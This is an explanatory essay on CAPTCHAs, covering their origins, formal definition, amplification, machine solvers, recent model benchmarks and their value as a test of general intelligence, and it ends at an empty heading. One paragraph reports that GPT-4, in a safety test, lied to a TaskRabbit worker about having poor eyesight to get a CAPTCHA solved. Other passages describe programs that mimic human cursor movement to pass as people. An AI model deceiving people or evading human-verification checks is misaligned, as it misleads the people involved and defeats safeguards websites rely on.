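An online poll in November 1999 showed why websites wanted such tests. The technology site Slashdot asked which university had the best graduate school in computer science. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) recounts that students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other university reached 1,000.

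### The first tests

The computer scientist Moni Naor had already suggested a remedy in *Verification of a human in the loop*, an unpublished manuscript from 1996. Before a website processed a request, the user would have to solve a problem that people find easy but the best known programs often get wrong. Yampolskiy lists four properties that Naor wanted such problems to have:

1. A program can generate many examples of the problem together with their answers.
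2. People can solve any example quickly and with few errors, by choosing from a menu or typing a few characters.
3. The best known programs fail a significant share of the time, even if their authors know exactly how the test generates its problems.
4. The problem is short to describe and takes up little space on the screen.

Naor's candidates included reading handwriting, recognising facial expressions and clicking on an animal's eye. ramimac.me's *A History of Human Interaction Proofs* (2023) quotes another, which asks what "it" refers to in "The dog killed the cat. It was taken to the morgue." This is the same kind of question as the one about the trophy and the suitcase. A test made of such questions would have had trouble meeting the first requirement, because at the time a person would have had to write each sentence.

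The search engine AltaVista put a similar idea into practice in 1997. Anyone could submit a web page to its index, and some people used programs to submit huge numbers of pages to push their sites up the rankings. *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems*, a patent AltaVista's researchers applied for in 1998, describes the solution. The server picks random characters, draws them in varied fonts, stretches and rotates them, and lays them over a confusing background such as a maze. It then compares what the visitor types with the original characters. The patent recommends eight characters and a limit of five minutes. Eight characters drawn from 36 letters and digits allow about 2.8 trillion possible strings, so a random guess is very unlikely to succeed. The patent also covers a spoken version with added noise.

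Baird and Popat (2002) report in *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis* that, according to AltaVista's chief scientist, the test cut automated submissions by more than 95%. Evidently most of the people submitting pages automatically had no program that could read the letters, or did not think one was worth writing. The best programs of the time might still have been able to read them, because AltaVista had only tried to defeat commercial text-recognition software.

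In September 2000 Yahoo's chief scientist, Udi Manber, took a similar problem to Carnegie Mellon. Programs were joining Yahoo's chat rooms and directing people to advertising sites. Manuel Blum, Luis von Ahn and John Langford responded by devising several tests, which they called CAPTCHAs, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". One of the tests, Gimpy, showed seven distorted and overlapping words from a dictionary of 850, and the visitor had to type any three. Yahoo adopted an easier version with a single word, because Manber worried that the original would put off real customers.

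### The formal definition

Nobody can prove that programs will never pass a test that people can pass. Von Ahn and colleagues considered the human brain a kind of program, which would mean that a program can already pass. They instead borrowed a method from cryptography. Many codes are secure only if splitting a very large number into its prime factors is hard. Cryptographers have not proved that it is, but they can sometimes prove that anyone who breaks a particular code could also factor such numbers. Von Ahn and colleagues wanted a similar proof for a CAPTCHA, showing that any program that passes it could also be used to solve an unsolved problem in AI.

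They wrote an AI problem as *P* = (*S*, *D*, *f*). For a test with distorted words, the three parts are:

- *S*, the set of instances, which contains every distorted picture the test could show;
- *D*, a probability distribution, which fixes how often each picture comes up;
- *f*, a function that gives the right answer for each picture, in this case the word.

A program solves the problem at level δ if it runs within a time limit τ and answers correctly with probability at least δ on pictures drawn from *D*. The problem is hard at that level if no current program can do this and AI researchers agree that such a program would be hard to find.

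The definition of a CAPTCHA adds three numbers. At least a share α of people must pass the test with a probability above β. If α is 0.9 and β is 0.95, for example, nine people in ten must each pass more than 95% of the time. The third number, η, concerns programs. There must be a hard AI problem *P* and a conversion procedure *A* such that, for any program *B*,

if *B* passes with probability above η, then *A* can use *B* to solve *P*.

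In the simplest CAPTCHAs, the conversion is trivial because the test is the hard problem itself. A program that can read the distorted words has solved the problem of reading words distorted in that way.

A test called MATCHA shows how the conversion works when the test is easier than the problem behind it. The visitor sees an ordinary picture and a distorted one, and has to say whether they show the same image. A correct "yes" passes, a wrong answer fails, and a correct "no" leads to another pair. The problem behind the test is harder, since it requires finding the original of a distorted picture in a whole collection. Suppose the collection has 1,000 equally likely pictures and a program passes MATCHA 99% of the time. Its owner can then attack the harder problem as follows:

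1. Pair the distorted picture with each of the 1,000 originals.
2. Run the program on every pair.
3. Keep the originals for which the program answers "yes".
4. Choose one of them at random.

The program will usually accept the right original, but may also accept up to about 20 wrong ones on average. Von Ahn and colleagues proved that for a collection of *N* pictures this procedure finds the original with a probability of at least

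η / (1 + 2*N*(1 − η)).

With η = 0.99 and *N* = 1,000, this is 0.99/21, or about 4.7%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. A program that passed 99.9% of the time would find the original at least a third of the time. MATCHA therefore meets the definition only if researchers agree that these modest success rates are hard to achieve.

A CAPTCHA's difficulty is tied to one problem, and nothing in the definition requires that problem to be AI-complete.

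Only an experiment can test the requirement about people. Baird and two colleagues at Berkeley ran one for PessimalPrint, a test that imitated bad printing and scanning. They varied the blurring, speckle and other flaws until they found settings at which ten graduate students could always read the words and three commercial text-recognition programs never could. But ten Berkeley graduate students are a poor sample of web users. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that success can depend on a person's native language or disabilities, and that a colour-blind person may fail a test that relies on telling colours apart.

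The definition also sets no limit on how long people may take, although a CAPTCHA that takes an hour would be useless in practice. *Cryptography Using CAPTCHA Puzzles* (Kumarasubramanian, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2012) later added requirements so that cryptographers could use CAPTCHAs in other kinds of security system.

### Why the method must be public

The "P" in CAPTCHA stands for "public", which means that an attacker may know everything about how the test works except the random choices behind each puzzle, such as which word the program picked and how it bent the letters.

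Von Ahn and colleagues explained the rule with an imaginary test based on a secret book. The test either picks a paragraph from the book or generates one with the best available text-writing program, then asks whether the paragraph makes sense. In 2003 no program could write a paragraph that made sense, and programs were about equally bad at judging whether one did, so the test might well have distinguished people from machines. But an attacker who got hold of the book could write a program that passed by answering "yes" to any paragraph in it and "no" to the rest. That program would require no advance in AI, so the test is not a CAPTCHA. Today the test would fail even if the book stayed secret, because language models can write paragraphs that make sense.

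*Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?* (Robinson, 2002) reports two practical reasons Blum gave for openness. If a test depends on a secret database, attackers can break into the computer that stores it instead of solving the puzzles. They can also learn part of the database by taking the test many times. The Carnegie Mellon group had to change one of its tests, Pix, which showed several pictures of the same object and asked what it was, because anyone with the database of labelled pictures could look up the answer. The revised program distorted each picture at random before showing it, so a simple search for the picture no longer worked.

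Distortion is useful because it is easy to apply and hard to undo. A program can turn one word into a practically endless supply of pictures, and it always knows the answer because it started with the word. Reading comprehension had no equivalent, since people wrote SQuAD's questions one at a time, and a website that used them as a CAPTCHA would have to assume that attackers had the answer key. The same applies to exam papers. A program that wrote new passages and questions would have solved the supply problem, but in 2003 programs were about as good at understanding text as at writing it, so one that could write the questions could probably answer them too. Von Ahn and colleagues considered a CAPTCHA based on text an important open problem, because people who can neither see nor hear cannot use pictures or sound.

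Many checks now called CAPTCHAs do not meet the 2003 definition. From 2013, Google's reCAPTCHA service analysed visitors' behaviour to estimate the risk that they were programs, and let some visitors through after they ticked a box. Google does not publish the full method, and a program that imitates an ordinary visitor's browsing history has not solved a recognised AI problem.

### Widening the gap by repetition

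When computers become fast enough to break a code, cryptographers can switch to longer keys. A CAPTCHA has no key to lengthen, but a website can require users to solve more than one puzzle. If the best program solves a puzzle 10% of the time, it will solve two in a row only 1% of the time.

People also make mistakes, so requiring every answer to be right shuts out some of them as well. It is better to allow a few errors. Suppose people solve a puzzle 95% of the time and a program solves it 30% of the time, and the website requires at least three right answers out of four. A visitor can pass by getting all four right, or by getting exactly three right, which can happen in four ways:

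- people: 0.95⁴ + 4 × 0.95³ × 0.05 = 0.986
- the program: 0.30⁴ + 4 × 0.30³ × 0.70 = 0.084

The human pass rate rises to 98.6% while the program's falls to 8.4%. Other rules give different results:

| Right answers required | People who pass | Program's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | 95% | 30% |
| 4 out of 4 | 81.5% | 0.8% |
| 3 out of 4 | 98.6% | 8.4% |
| 7 out of 10 | 99.9% | 1.1% |

Von Ahn and colleagues proved that enough puzzles and a suitable threshold can widen any gap between the success rates of people and programs until people almost always pass and programs almost never do. The number of puzzles needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap can require four times as many. If a program improved to solving 85% of puzzles while people stayed at 95%, a website would need roughly 180 puzzles to pass 99% of people and only 1% of programs, which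 would take a visitor about half an hour at ten seconds per puzzle.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, meaning that success on one puzzle does not change the chance of success on the next. A website can violate this assumption by accident. For example, a program might read three fonts out of ten perfectly and the others not at all. If the website picks a new font at random for every puzzle, the program passes at least three of four puzzles only 8.4% of the time. If all four puzzles use the same font, it passes 30% of the time, the same as with a single puzzle.

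The assumption can also fail for people. An average of 95% might mean that everyone occasionally makes a mistake, or that 95% of people always succeed and the other 5% cannot see the letters. In the second case, requiring three successes in four attempts still excludes that 5%. The formal result allows for this, because repetition brings β close to 1 but leaves α, the share of people who can do the task, unchanged.

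A program can also try again. At a pass rate of 8.4%, it needs about 12 attempts to open one account, or 48 puzzles, compared with three or four puzzles when the website asks for only one right answer. This slows the program down, but a website that wants to stop it also has to limit the number of attempts.

Von Ahn and colleagues' proof covers puzzles given one after another. Proofs are harder for puzzles shown all at once, because a program can look at the whole set before answering any of them. Canetti, Halevi and Steiner studied this case in *Hardness amplification of weakly verifiable puzzles*, for puzzles whose answers only the puzzle-maker can easily check. Their result concerned solving every puzzle in the set, which is also difficult for people. In *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems*, Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets were the first to prove that the gap between people and programs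 also widens when the puzzles are shown together and some errors are allowed.

### The win-win argument

Von Ahn and colleagues argued that a CAPTCHA is useful whether or not anyone breaks it, because it lets websites tell people from programs until someone breaks it, and breaking it solves a useful AI problem. They contrasted this with factoring, where a fast method would be useful mainly for breaking codes. A program that could read badly distorted text could help digitise old books, and one that could pick out words from background noise might lead to better hearing aids.

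They also worked out in detail how a program that can break a picture CAPTCHA could be used for secret communication. Two people could send each other ordinary photographs, with a shared key determining which hidden bit, 0 or 1, each subject stands for. A censor who suspected this might slightly distort every photograph to destroy any hidden message, but the message would survive if the recipient's program could still recognise what the photographs showed.

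The argument does not cover some ways a CAPTCHA can fail. By 2002 account abuse at Yahoo was still increasing despite its CAPTCHA. Manber did not know whether programs were solving the puzzles or getting around them, but at least some companies seemed to be paying people to spend hours a day solving them. When people are paid to solve the puzzles, the website loses its protection without any advance in AI.

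Even when a program does the solving, the gain can be small. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, thought it was probably feasible to write a dedicated program for each of the early CAPTCHAs, but a waste of time, since a simple change to the puzzle would defeat it. For example, one early sound test overlapped English words with words in other languages. After someone broke it, the designers also distorted the tone of the English words. Baird replied that even dedicated programs were harder to write than they looked, because they had to be automatic, fast and accurate on a wide range of images.

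Malik and his colleague Greg Mori soon wrote a program that usually read Yahoo's distorted words, and they considered it significant progress in text recognition generally. They may well have been right, but only tests on other kinds of text could show it. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had proved that a program that passes Yahoo's test could read text distorted in other ways. The formal guarantee covers only the pictures and distortions named in the problem's definition.

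### A standard that moves

Under the 2003 definition, a problem is hard if current programs fail at it and experts expect them to keep failing for a while. Yampolskiy describes this as a "democratic consensus" among AI researchers. An unchanged test can therefore stop being a CAPTCHA once somebody writes a better program or the experts change their minds.

Blum expected this to happen to every CAPTCHA. He pointed out that people had once thought chess was too hard for programs, and he did not believe there was any intellectual task that only people could do. The designers were not very worried, because a CAPTCHA only has to work for the few minutes it takes to open an account. An encrypted letter may have to stay secret for decades, but a website can replace a broken CAPTCHA the next day, and the program that broke it cannot undo decisions the website made before the program existed.

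Designers still work this way. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) introduces 27 kinds of puzzle built around tasks on which people did better than the AI models available at the time. Models released since then may already have closed some of those gaps. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) argues that developers can train a model on any task for which they can collect enough labelled examples, so a type of puzzle that never changes will eventually fail.

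The gap can also reverse. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) proposes tests that admit AI agents and keep people out. One task is to answer questions from many fields within a time limit too short for a person. Plain arithmetic would not work, because a simple script could do it without reasoning.

This makes a CAPTCHA an awkward measure of progress in AI. Exam marks from 2003 and 2026 can be compared if the paper is the same, but passing current CAPTCHAs is a different achievement each year. Different CAPTCHAs also test unrelated abilities. One of Carnegie Mellon's early tests, Bongo, showed two groups of patterned blocks and asked which group a new block belonged to. By 2002 a researcher at Indiana University had spent years writing a program that could quickly solve this kind of puzzle. That same year, Malik still did not know how to write a program that could read the seven overlapping words in Gimpy.

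## How machines came to solve CAPTCHAs

In 2003, Mori and Malik published a program that could read Gimpy, a CAPTCHA that showed seven overlapping words. It named three of the words in 33% of the pictures, and on the easier single-word version it was right 92% of the time. The program compared shapes in the picture with letters and with the words in the test's dictionary, so it could identify a word without reading every letter. Comparing shapes also works on many other objects, but the dictionary helped only with this test and would not have helped if the test had switched to random letters.

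### Separating letters and naming them

Reading a row of distorted letters requires working out which marks belong to which letter (segmentation) and naming each letter (recognition). A program that separates the letters wrongly will misread them however good it is at recognition. For example, it may read an "r" and an "n" that touch as an "m".

In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2004), Chellapilla and Simard looked for tasks that people still did better than machine learning. They studied CAPTCHAs, which websites used because machines were expected to do worse on them than people, and found that most were pure recognition tasks that machine learning solved easily.

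A year later, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues asked people and neural networks to name single distorted characters in *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (2005). The networks did at least as well as people under all the common kinds of distortion, so distorting the letters further would have hurt people more than programs. That left segmentation as the main obstacle for programs. Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues designed tests around segmentation in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2005), and warned that CAPTCHAs were becoming harder for genuine users as attackers improved.

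Segmentation errors can greatly reduce the number of puzzles a program solves. Suppose a program names 95% of single letters correctly but finds the right boundaries between letters in only one picture out of ten. If the letters were already separated, it would read all eight letters of a puzzle correctly 0.95⁸, or 66%, of the time. When it also has to find the boundaries, it solves only 6.6% of the puzzles.

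Even a 6.6% success rate is a serious security failure for the website. Security researchers commonly consider a CAPTCHA broken once a program solves 1% of the puzzles, because a program that makes 10,000 attempts a day would then open 100 accounts. A program that has "broken" a CAPTCHA by this standard may therefore still read very badly.

Many early solvers were dedicated programs of the kind Malik had described. Ticketmaster sued a technology company that got past its CAPTCHA to buy huge numbers of concert tickets. Dileep George, a co-founder of Vicarious, told WGBH (2017) that slight changes to the puzzle would stop such programs.

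Deep neural networks, which learn their own features from examples, largely overcame the segmentation problem. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) describes a network that Google researchers built to read house numbers in street photographs. It read the whole number from the picture, without a separate step to divide it into digits. A slightly modified network read the hardest distorted words in Google's reCAPTCHA with 99.8% accuracy, but the researchers had to train it on millions of CAPTCHA images.

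### The Recursive Cortical Network

In October 2013 Vicarious (2013) announced, under the headline "Vicarious AI Passes First Turing Test", that its software solved up to 90% of modern CAPTCHAs. It said the software needed little data or computing power. According to Live Science, critics wanted a peer-reviewed paper before they would accept the claims. Vicarious did not publish one until 2017.

The paper described the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN), whose structure imitates parts of the brain's visual system. One version of RCN solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHA's puzzles, 64.4% of BotDetect's, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. RCN reached 90% only when Vicarious tuned it to a single style.

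As a measure of solving ability, these results were unremarkable. *This Machine Kills CAPTCHAs*, a news article from the time, reports that Vicarious also trained an ordinary deep network for comparison:

| | RCN | Ordinary deep network |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA puzzles solved | 66.6% | 89.9% |
| Training material | Five clean examples of each character | 2.3 million CAPTCHA images |
| Effect of slightly wider letter spacing | Accuracy held up | Accuracy fell sharply |

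People solved only about 87% of the same puzzles, partly because some were ambiguous. The ordinary network scored higher than people did, and RCN scored 20 percentage points lower. Vicarious considered RCN the more important result because of the other two rows.

RCN learned its letters from an ordinary printed font and had to work out what distortion had done to them. In outline, it read a puzzle as follows:

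1. It stored each letter as a set of short pieces of outline. The pieces could shift a little, but links between neighbours kept the outline continuous.
2. It proposed letters that fitted the edges in each part of the picture.
3. It worked back from each proposed letter to the edges that the letter should produce, and compared these with the picture.
4. It kept the combination of letters that best explained the picture as a whole.

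George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, give the example of a group of strokes that looks like an "m". RCN rejects the "m" because "un" better explains the strokes together with the marks around them. It segments and recognizes letters at the same time, because choosing the letters also determines where each one ends.

RCN modelled surfaces, meaning colour and texture, separately from contours. It assumed that neighbouring patches of a surface look alike unless an outline runs between them. People seem to separate the two in a similar way, since they recognise a rainbow-coloured banana or a chair made of ice the first time they see one. A system that learns a hundred shapes and a hundred textures separately has only 200 things to learn, rather than 10,000 combinations.

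### Why few examples mattered more than the solve rate

George and colleagues base their case for data efficiency on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is efficient at every possible problem. A method learns quickly only if it starts with suitable assumptions. More assumptions speed up learning but limit the problems the method can handle. People learn a wide range of things from few examples, so the brain's assumptions must be specific enough to make learning fast and general enough to apply to many tasks. On this view, building AGI largely means finding those assumptions.

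A high solve rate after training on millions of examples is poor evidence of progress, because the system may have fitted itself to only one kind of puzzle and need millions more examples for the next. Learning from five examples suggests that the system started with good assumptions, which might help it with other problems.

Vicarious also tested RCN on other tasks, and the same model could classify objects, separate them from the background, fill in missing parts and draw new versions of a letter. The 2017 paper *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* reports that RCN outperformed deep networks at reading text in photographs while using 300 times less training data. Brenden Lake, a New York University researcher who was not involved, said in Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do* that RCN was "definitely grasping some important structure"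 in letters, though he was not sure that its new letters would pass for a person's. George called the work "a small step" towards general AI.

All these tasks were visual, and RCN's assumptions were a drawback even for some visual tasks. George expected that RCN, like people, would have great difficulty learning QR codes, which lack the smooth outlines of natural objects, although an ordinary network can learn them easily.

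A 2018 result weakened the claim that learning from little data required a brain-like design. In *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yousef, Hussain and Mohammed (2018) trained a fairly ordinary network on about 500 reCAPTCHA images. Its accuracy was more than 20 points higher than RCN's and reached the human level. They stretched and warped the training images at random, which taught the network that a bent A is still an A. This is also an assumption about the world, as George's general argument requires, but the network got it from the training images rather than from a model of the visual cortex. However, the network trained on actual CAPTCHAs, whereas RCN had learned its letters from clean print, so the experiment did not match RCN's success with styles it had never seen.

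General-purpose models have since acquired much of the flexibility that George wanted, but through a method he distrusted, training on enormous amounts of data. Once trained, they can often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. This suggests that a system can learn new tasks quickly even if its original training was extremely inefficient.

### Pictures, behaviour and paid solvers

Google cited the 99.8% result in 2014 when it began to replace distorted text. Visitors whose behaviour looked suspicious got a grid of photographs instead and had to click, for example, every square with a traffic light. To pass, a program had to recognise objects from different angles and in different settings.

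Object recognition was improving quickly for reasons unrelated to CAPTCHAs. In 2016 Suphannee Sivakorn and colleagues at Columbia University solved about 71% of reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles and 83.5% of Facebook's, with the help of existing services that label photographs. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich solved all the reCAPTCHA picture puzzles they attempted, using an object-recognition program that they had trained further on street images. Object recognition has many other uses, such as in driving, but the ETH program only had to recognize a short list of objects, such as buses and crossings, and could not have explained what a bus is for.

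Machines came to solve CAPTCHAs for blind visitors in a similar way. By 2017 a program from the University of Maryland was solving reCAPTCHA's spoken puzzles in a few seconds with over 85% accuracy, because ordinary speech recognition had become good enough.

The ETH researchers also found that reCAPTCHA relied heavily on background information such as a visitor's browsing history. Other researchers trained programs to imitate human cursor movements, which has little use other than making a program pass for a person.

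The best comparison with people from before the current models is a 2023 study led by Andrew Searles at the University of California, Irvine. He and his colleagues paid 1,400 people online to solve ten CAPTCHAs each, 14,000 in all, and set their results beside those that other researchers had published for programs:

| Type of puzzle | People: accuracy | People: seconds | Programs: accuracy | Programs: seconds |
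|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 50–84% | 9–15 | 99.8% | under 1 |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 81% | 15–26 | 85% | 17.5 |
| hCaptcha pictures | 71–81% | 18–32 | 98% | 14.9 |

Programs were more accurate than people on all three types, so none still met the formal definition of a CAPTCHA. The comparison is rough, because the results for programs came from separate experiments on different sets of puzzles, some of them years older. Paid participants may also hurry. But the programs' lead on distorted text is far too large for these problems to explain.

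A website cannot tell from a correct answer whether a program produced it. Companies seemed to be paying people to solve Yahoo's puzzles in 2002, and others now sell this labour as a service. According to studies cited in *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), these workers get 80–90% right on the first attempt, usually within seconds, for between half a cent and two cents per puzzle. An automated account may therefore pass thousands of checks that people solved for it. Some companies now combine these workers with AI models.

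OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a safety test in which the model got past a CAPTCHA by asking a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker supplied the answer. This was evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone to reach a goal, but not that it could read the puzzle. To show that a machine has solved a CAPTCHA on its own, researchers need a record of everything it did, including any outside help.

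### General-purpose models take the test

A general-purpose model can attempt a CAPTCHA without special preparation. If it succeeds, it is at least using an ability that it also has for other tasks.

Wang and colleagues gave 378 puzzles of 18 types to seven models from 2025, counting GPT-5.1 twice because it was run with and without extended reasoning. Given the instructions a human visitor would see, the models solved an average of 42.3% on the first try. GPT-5 did best, at 59.4%. More carefully written instructions raised the average only to 43.4%.

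Scores varied widely between types of CAPTCHA. Models averaged above 60% on picking out an animal or following a simple path. They mostly scored below 20% on adding up the numbers on scattered dice, clicking icons in a given order, marking the end of a road, finding the largest region, rotating an object to match another, and selecting every square containing part of an object.

A model that solves 40% of CAPTCHAs on the first try can defeat most websites, because it will pass at least once in three independent attempts 78% of the time. As a measure of ability, though, a score of 40% means that the model usually fails.

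*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, from February 2026, reported that leading models already scored between 80% and 100% on older puzzle types. But it also introduced 27 new types, and on 519 puzzles of these types the best model, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, solved only 5.9%. People solved 98.8%, in 31 seconds on average.

The researchers selected puzzles to produce a gap between people and models, keeping a type only if Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90% of a small sample. As with Humanity's Last Exam, a low initial score was therefore partly guaranteed. But the selection used only one model, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Alibaba also failed, so the models evidently shared some weaknesses. The result shows that people could still easily do certain things that no leading model could, but it does not estimate how often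 models fail at ordinary puzzles.

Four months later, the best score on another benchmark was 90%. *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"; Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle on simulated web pages, where they had to click and drag as a visitor would. The best score differs from that on *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* mostly because *HLL* did not exclude the types of puzzle that models could solve.

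| Model | Basic puzzles | Harder versions of five types | Eight types with a check on the model's movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 37.0% | 26.3% |

Four of the eight models read every distorted word correctly. The hardest type of CAPTCHA for most of the eight was clicking small icons in a given order, where the best score was 55.5%. The ranking of the models also changed with the type of CAPTCHA. Claude Opus 4.6 restored 96.5% of scrambled pictures and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 53.75%, but Gemini scored higher on rearranging pieces on a board, 88% to 63%.

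Song and colleagues also surrounded the puzzles with distracting web content. Claude Opus 4.6's average score fell to 79.2%, but GPT-5.4's rose slightly to 70.4%. On one sliding puzzle, GPT-5.4's score rose from 68.5% to 100%. Distractions are unlikely to make a puzzle easier, so small differences between the scores may mean little.

### Seeing, reasoning and using the page

Models can fail the same puzzle for different reasons. Song and colleagues found that weak models often misread the picture, while mid-level ones found the right object but clicked in the wrong place. The strongest models mostly failed when they had to keep track of a puzzle that changed with each move.

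In the dice puzzle, GPT-5 misread the dice but added up its own numbers correctly. It answered 92 when the total was 69, probably because it counted the sides of some dice as well as the tops, or counted some dice twice. In the four failures that Wang and colleagues examined, its totals were 9 to 26 too high.

Failures on the puzzle in which a model must mark the end of a road are harder to diagnose. GPT-5 described following the road carefully, then clicked more than 700 pixels from the right place. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model understood the puzzle but failed to convert its understanding into coordinates. But GPT-5 described the end of the road as low in the picture, near where it clicked, while the correct point was much higher. It seems to have followed the road wrongly and clicked where it meant to. A model's explanation may also not reflect how it arrived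 at its answer.

A study at Bern University of Applied Sciences provides clearer evidence that models have trouble locating objects. Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (2026) reports that models had to click the one ring with a gap among many coloured rings, and mostly failed even though their descriptions were right. One correctly described a cyan ring as being in the lower central area but could not give its position precisely enough to click it. On a grid of nine pictures, xAI's Grok found the insects but gave the wrong numbers for their squares, once choosing a nonexistent square ten.

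Turning on Grok's reasoning mode took it from almost useless to nearly perfect on the same insect grid pictures. Extra reasoning helped far less on the puzzles in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.6% to only 3.2%, and running GPT-5.2 at its highest setting cost more than $3,000. Longer reasoning does not help a model that has misunderstood how the page works. In one failed attempt at a jigsaw, for example, the model looked at the right part of the page but pressed "Submit" without dragging the piece.

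Some puzzles depend on movement, so no single image contains the answer. A person watches continuously, but the models in this experiment received a new screenshot only at each step. On one type of movement puzzle, people scored 90% and the best model scored 5%. This gap may be due as much to how the software supplied images as to the model's ability to interpret them. The choice of software also affected scores more generally. On a smaller set of puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 solved none with one program for controlling the browser and 4.4% with another.

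The movement check in *HLL* tests whether the solver drags and clicks as a person would. It rejects even a correct answer if, for example, a slider jumps to its final position or every click lands at almost the same point relative to its target. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the sliding puzzles when only the answer counted, but 10% with the check. It could evidently find the right position, but did not move the slider like a person. A website has good reason to look for such differences, but they are less useful for assessing intelligence, since a person using an unusual input device might fail for the same reason.

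A very simple program can still beat a general model. In another of the Bern puzzles, the visitor rotates a circular piece of a photograph until it fits its surroundings. A script that could only align circles, using decades-old geometric methods, solved all ten examples in 0.006 seconds each. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds and got seven right, while GPT-4o and Grok got one each, about the same as guessing among the eight possible answers. When the researchers let the models use the script, GPT-4o and Grok used its answers and scored 100%. Gemini sometimes gave a different answer and scored 80%.

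### Newer results

Well-designed software can make an older model much better at CAPTCHAs. *CaptchaAgent* (October 2026) solved 46.8% of 225 puzzles on the first try using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Adding its software for structured visual reasoning raised the score of each of three models by 21 to 26 points. Such scores therefore partly reflect the work of the people who designed the software.

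The most impressive result by a model working alone is in *I'm Not a Robot*, a game by the developer Neal Agarwal that parodies CAPTCHAs in 48 levels. Players park a self-driving taxi, find symbols in the dark, play chess against Deep Blue and keep time in a dancing game. In September 2026 an OpenAI researcher published a video of GPT-6 Astra completing every level without a mistake, according to unwire.hk's *CAPTCHA 驗證機制面臨過時危機 OpenAI GPT-6 Astra 零失誤全通 48 關人機測試* (2026).

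An AI assistant called Tag had completed the same 48 levels in March, but by reading and changing the page's code. Astra used the normal interface, so it had to see, plan and control the cursor with good timing, often within the same level. Models lacked these abilities in the studies from earlier in the year. The video shows that one model can combine them across very different tasks. It is weaker evidence that Astra can do so reliably, because a company chose which attempt to publish, and the levels had been public long enough for a model to have learned about them in training.

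In the same month, the security expert Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, drew attention to a transcript released by Anthropic. It shows one of the company's most powerful Claude models, available only to selected users, trying to pick the shape that did not match the others. The model kept re-examining the same pictures and its own conclusions until the puzzle expired. A single transcript cannot show how often this happens, and the model was not Astra. To find out whether the gap has closed, researchers would have to give Astra and a group of people the same newly made puzzles, including the moving ones from *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, and report every attempt.

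## Whether solving CAPTCHAs could show general intelligence

The "T" in CAPTCHA stands for "Turing", and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, classes the CAPTCHA as a reverse Turing test because a program is the judge and the visitor does not compete with a real person. He also points out that when an imitator fools a judge, either the imitator is good or the judge is bad. The program behind a text CAPTCHA is much easier to fool than the interrogator in Turing's game, because the interrogator can ask about anything, while the program only compares the visitor's answer with a stored one.

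### Solving one CAPTCHA from the web

Few researchers would say that a program shows general intelligence by solving a website's CAPTCHA. In *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems* (2017), Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wrote that when a bot breaks complex CAPTCHAs, "we nevertheless hesitate to ascribe general intelligence to it". They reviewed about thirty programs, the oldest from the 1960s, that took intelligence tests made for people. Very few could attempt more than one kind of test. The more specific a test was, the easier it was to write a program for that test alone, and a website's CAPTCHA is usually more specific than any IQ test.

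Solving many kinds of CAPTCHA is better evidence of general intelligence than solving one kind, but a programmer can fake this breadth with what Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the "big switch". This is a small program that recognises the type of problem and passes it to a solver written for that type. With a switch and 18 solvers, a program could handle all 18 types of puzzle that Wang and colleagues collected and still fail on a nineteenth.

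One remedy they suggest is combining existing problems into new ones. For example, a puzzle might require adding up only the dice that lie on a picture of a bus. The switch has separate solvers for dice and buses but no way to combine them, while a general-purpose model can at least read the instruction and attempt the puzzle.

CAPTCHAs also change too often to serve as a measure. Hernández Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, called them quick and practical but complained that they "soon become obsolete". Designers made CAPTCHAs to tell people from the machines of the time, not to evaluate intelligence. If passing AltaVista's 1997 test had been the standard for general intelligence, programs built only to read letters would later have met the standard. Using whatever CAPTCHAs websites currently use avoids this problem, but then an unchanged machine could pass one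 year and fail the next.

Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. Hernández-Orallo describes a cycle of "challenge-solve-and-replace", in which researchers drop a benchmark once machines reach the human score and bring in a harder one, as they did when SQuAD 2.0 followed SQuAD. People who think AI is already general often complain that sceptics keep moving the goalposts. The complaint is fair if the old test's only fault was that a machine passed it, but not if a narrow program could pass it, as with most web CAPTCHAs, or if a shortcut was enough, because then the test never measured what its designers hoped.

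### A CAPTCHA too large for people

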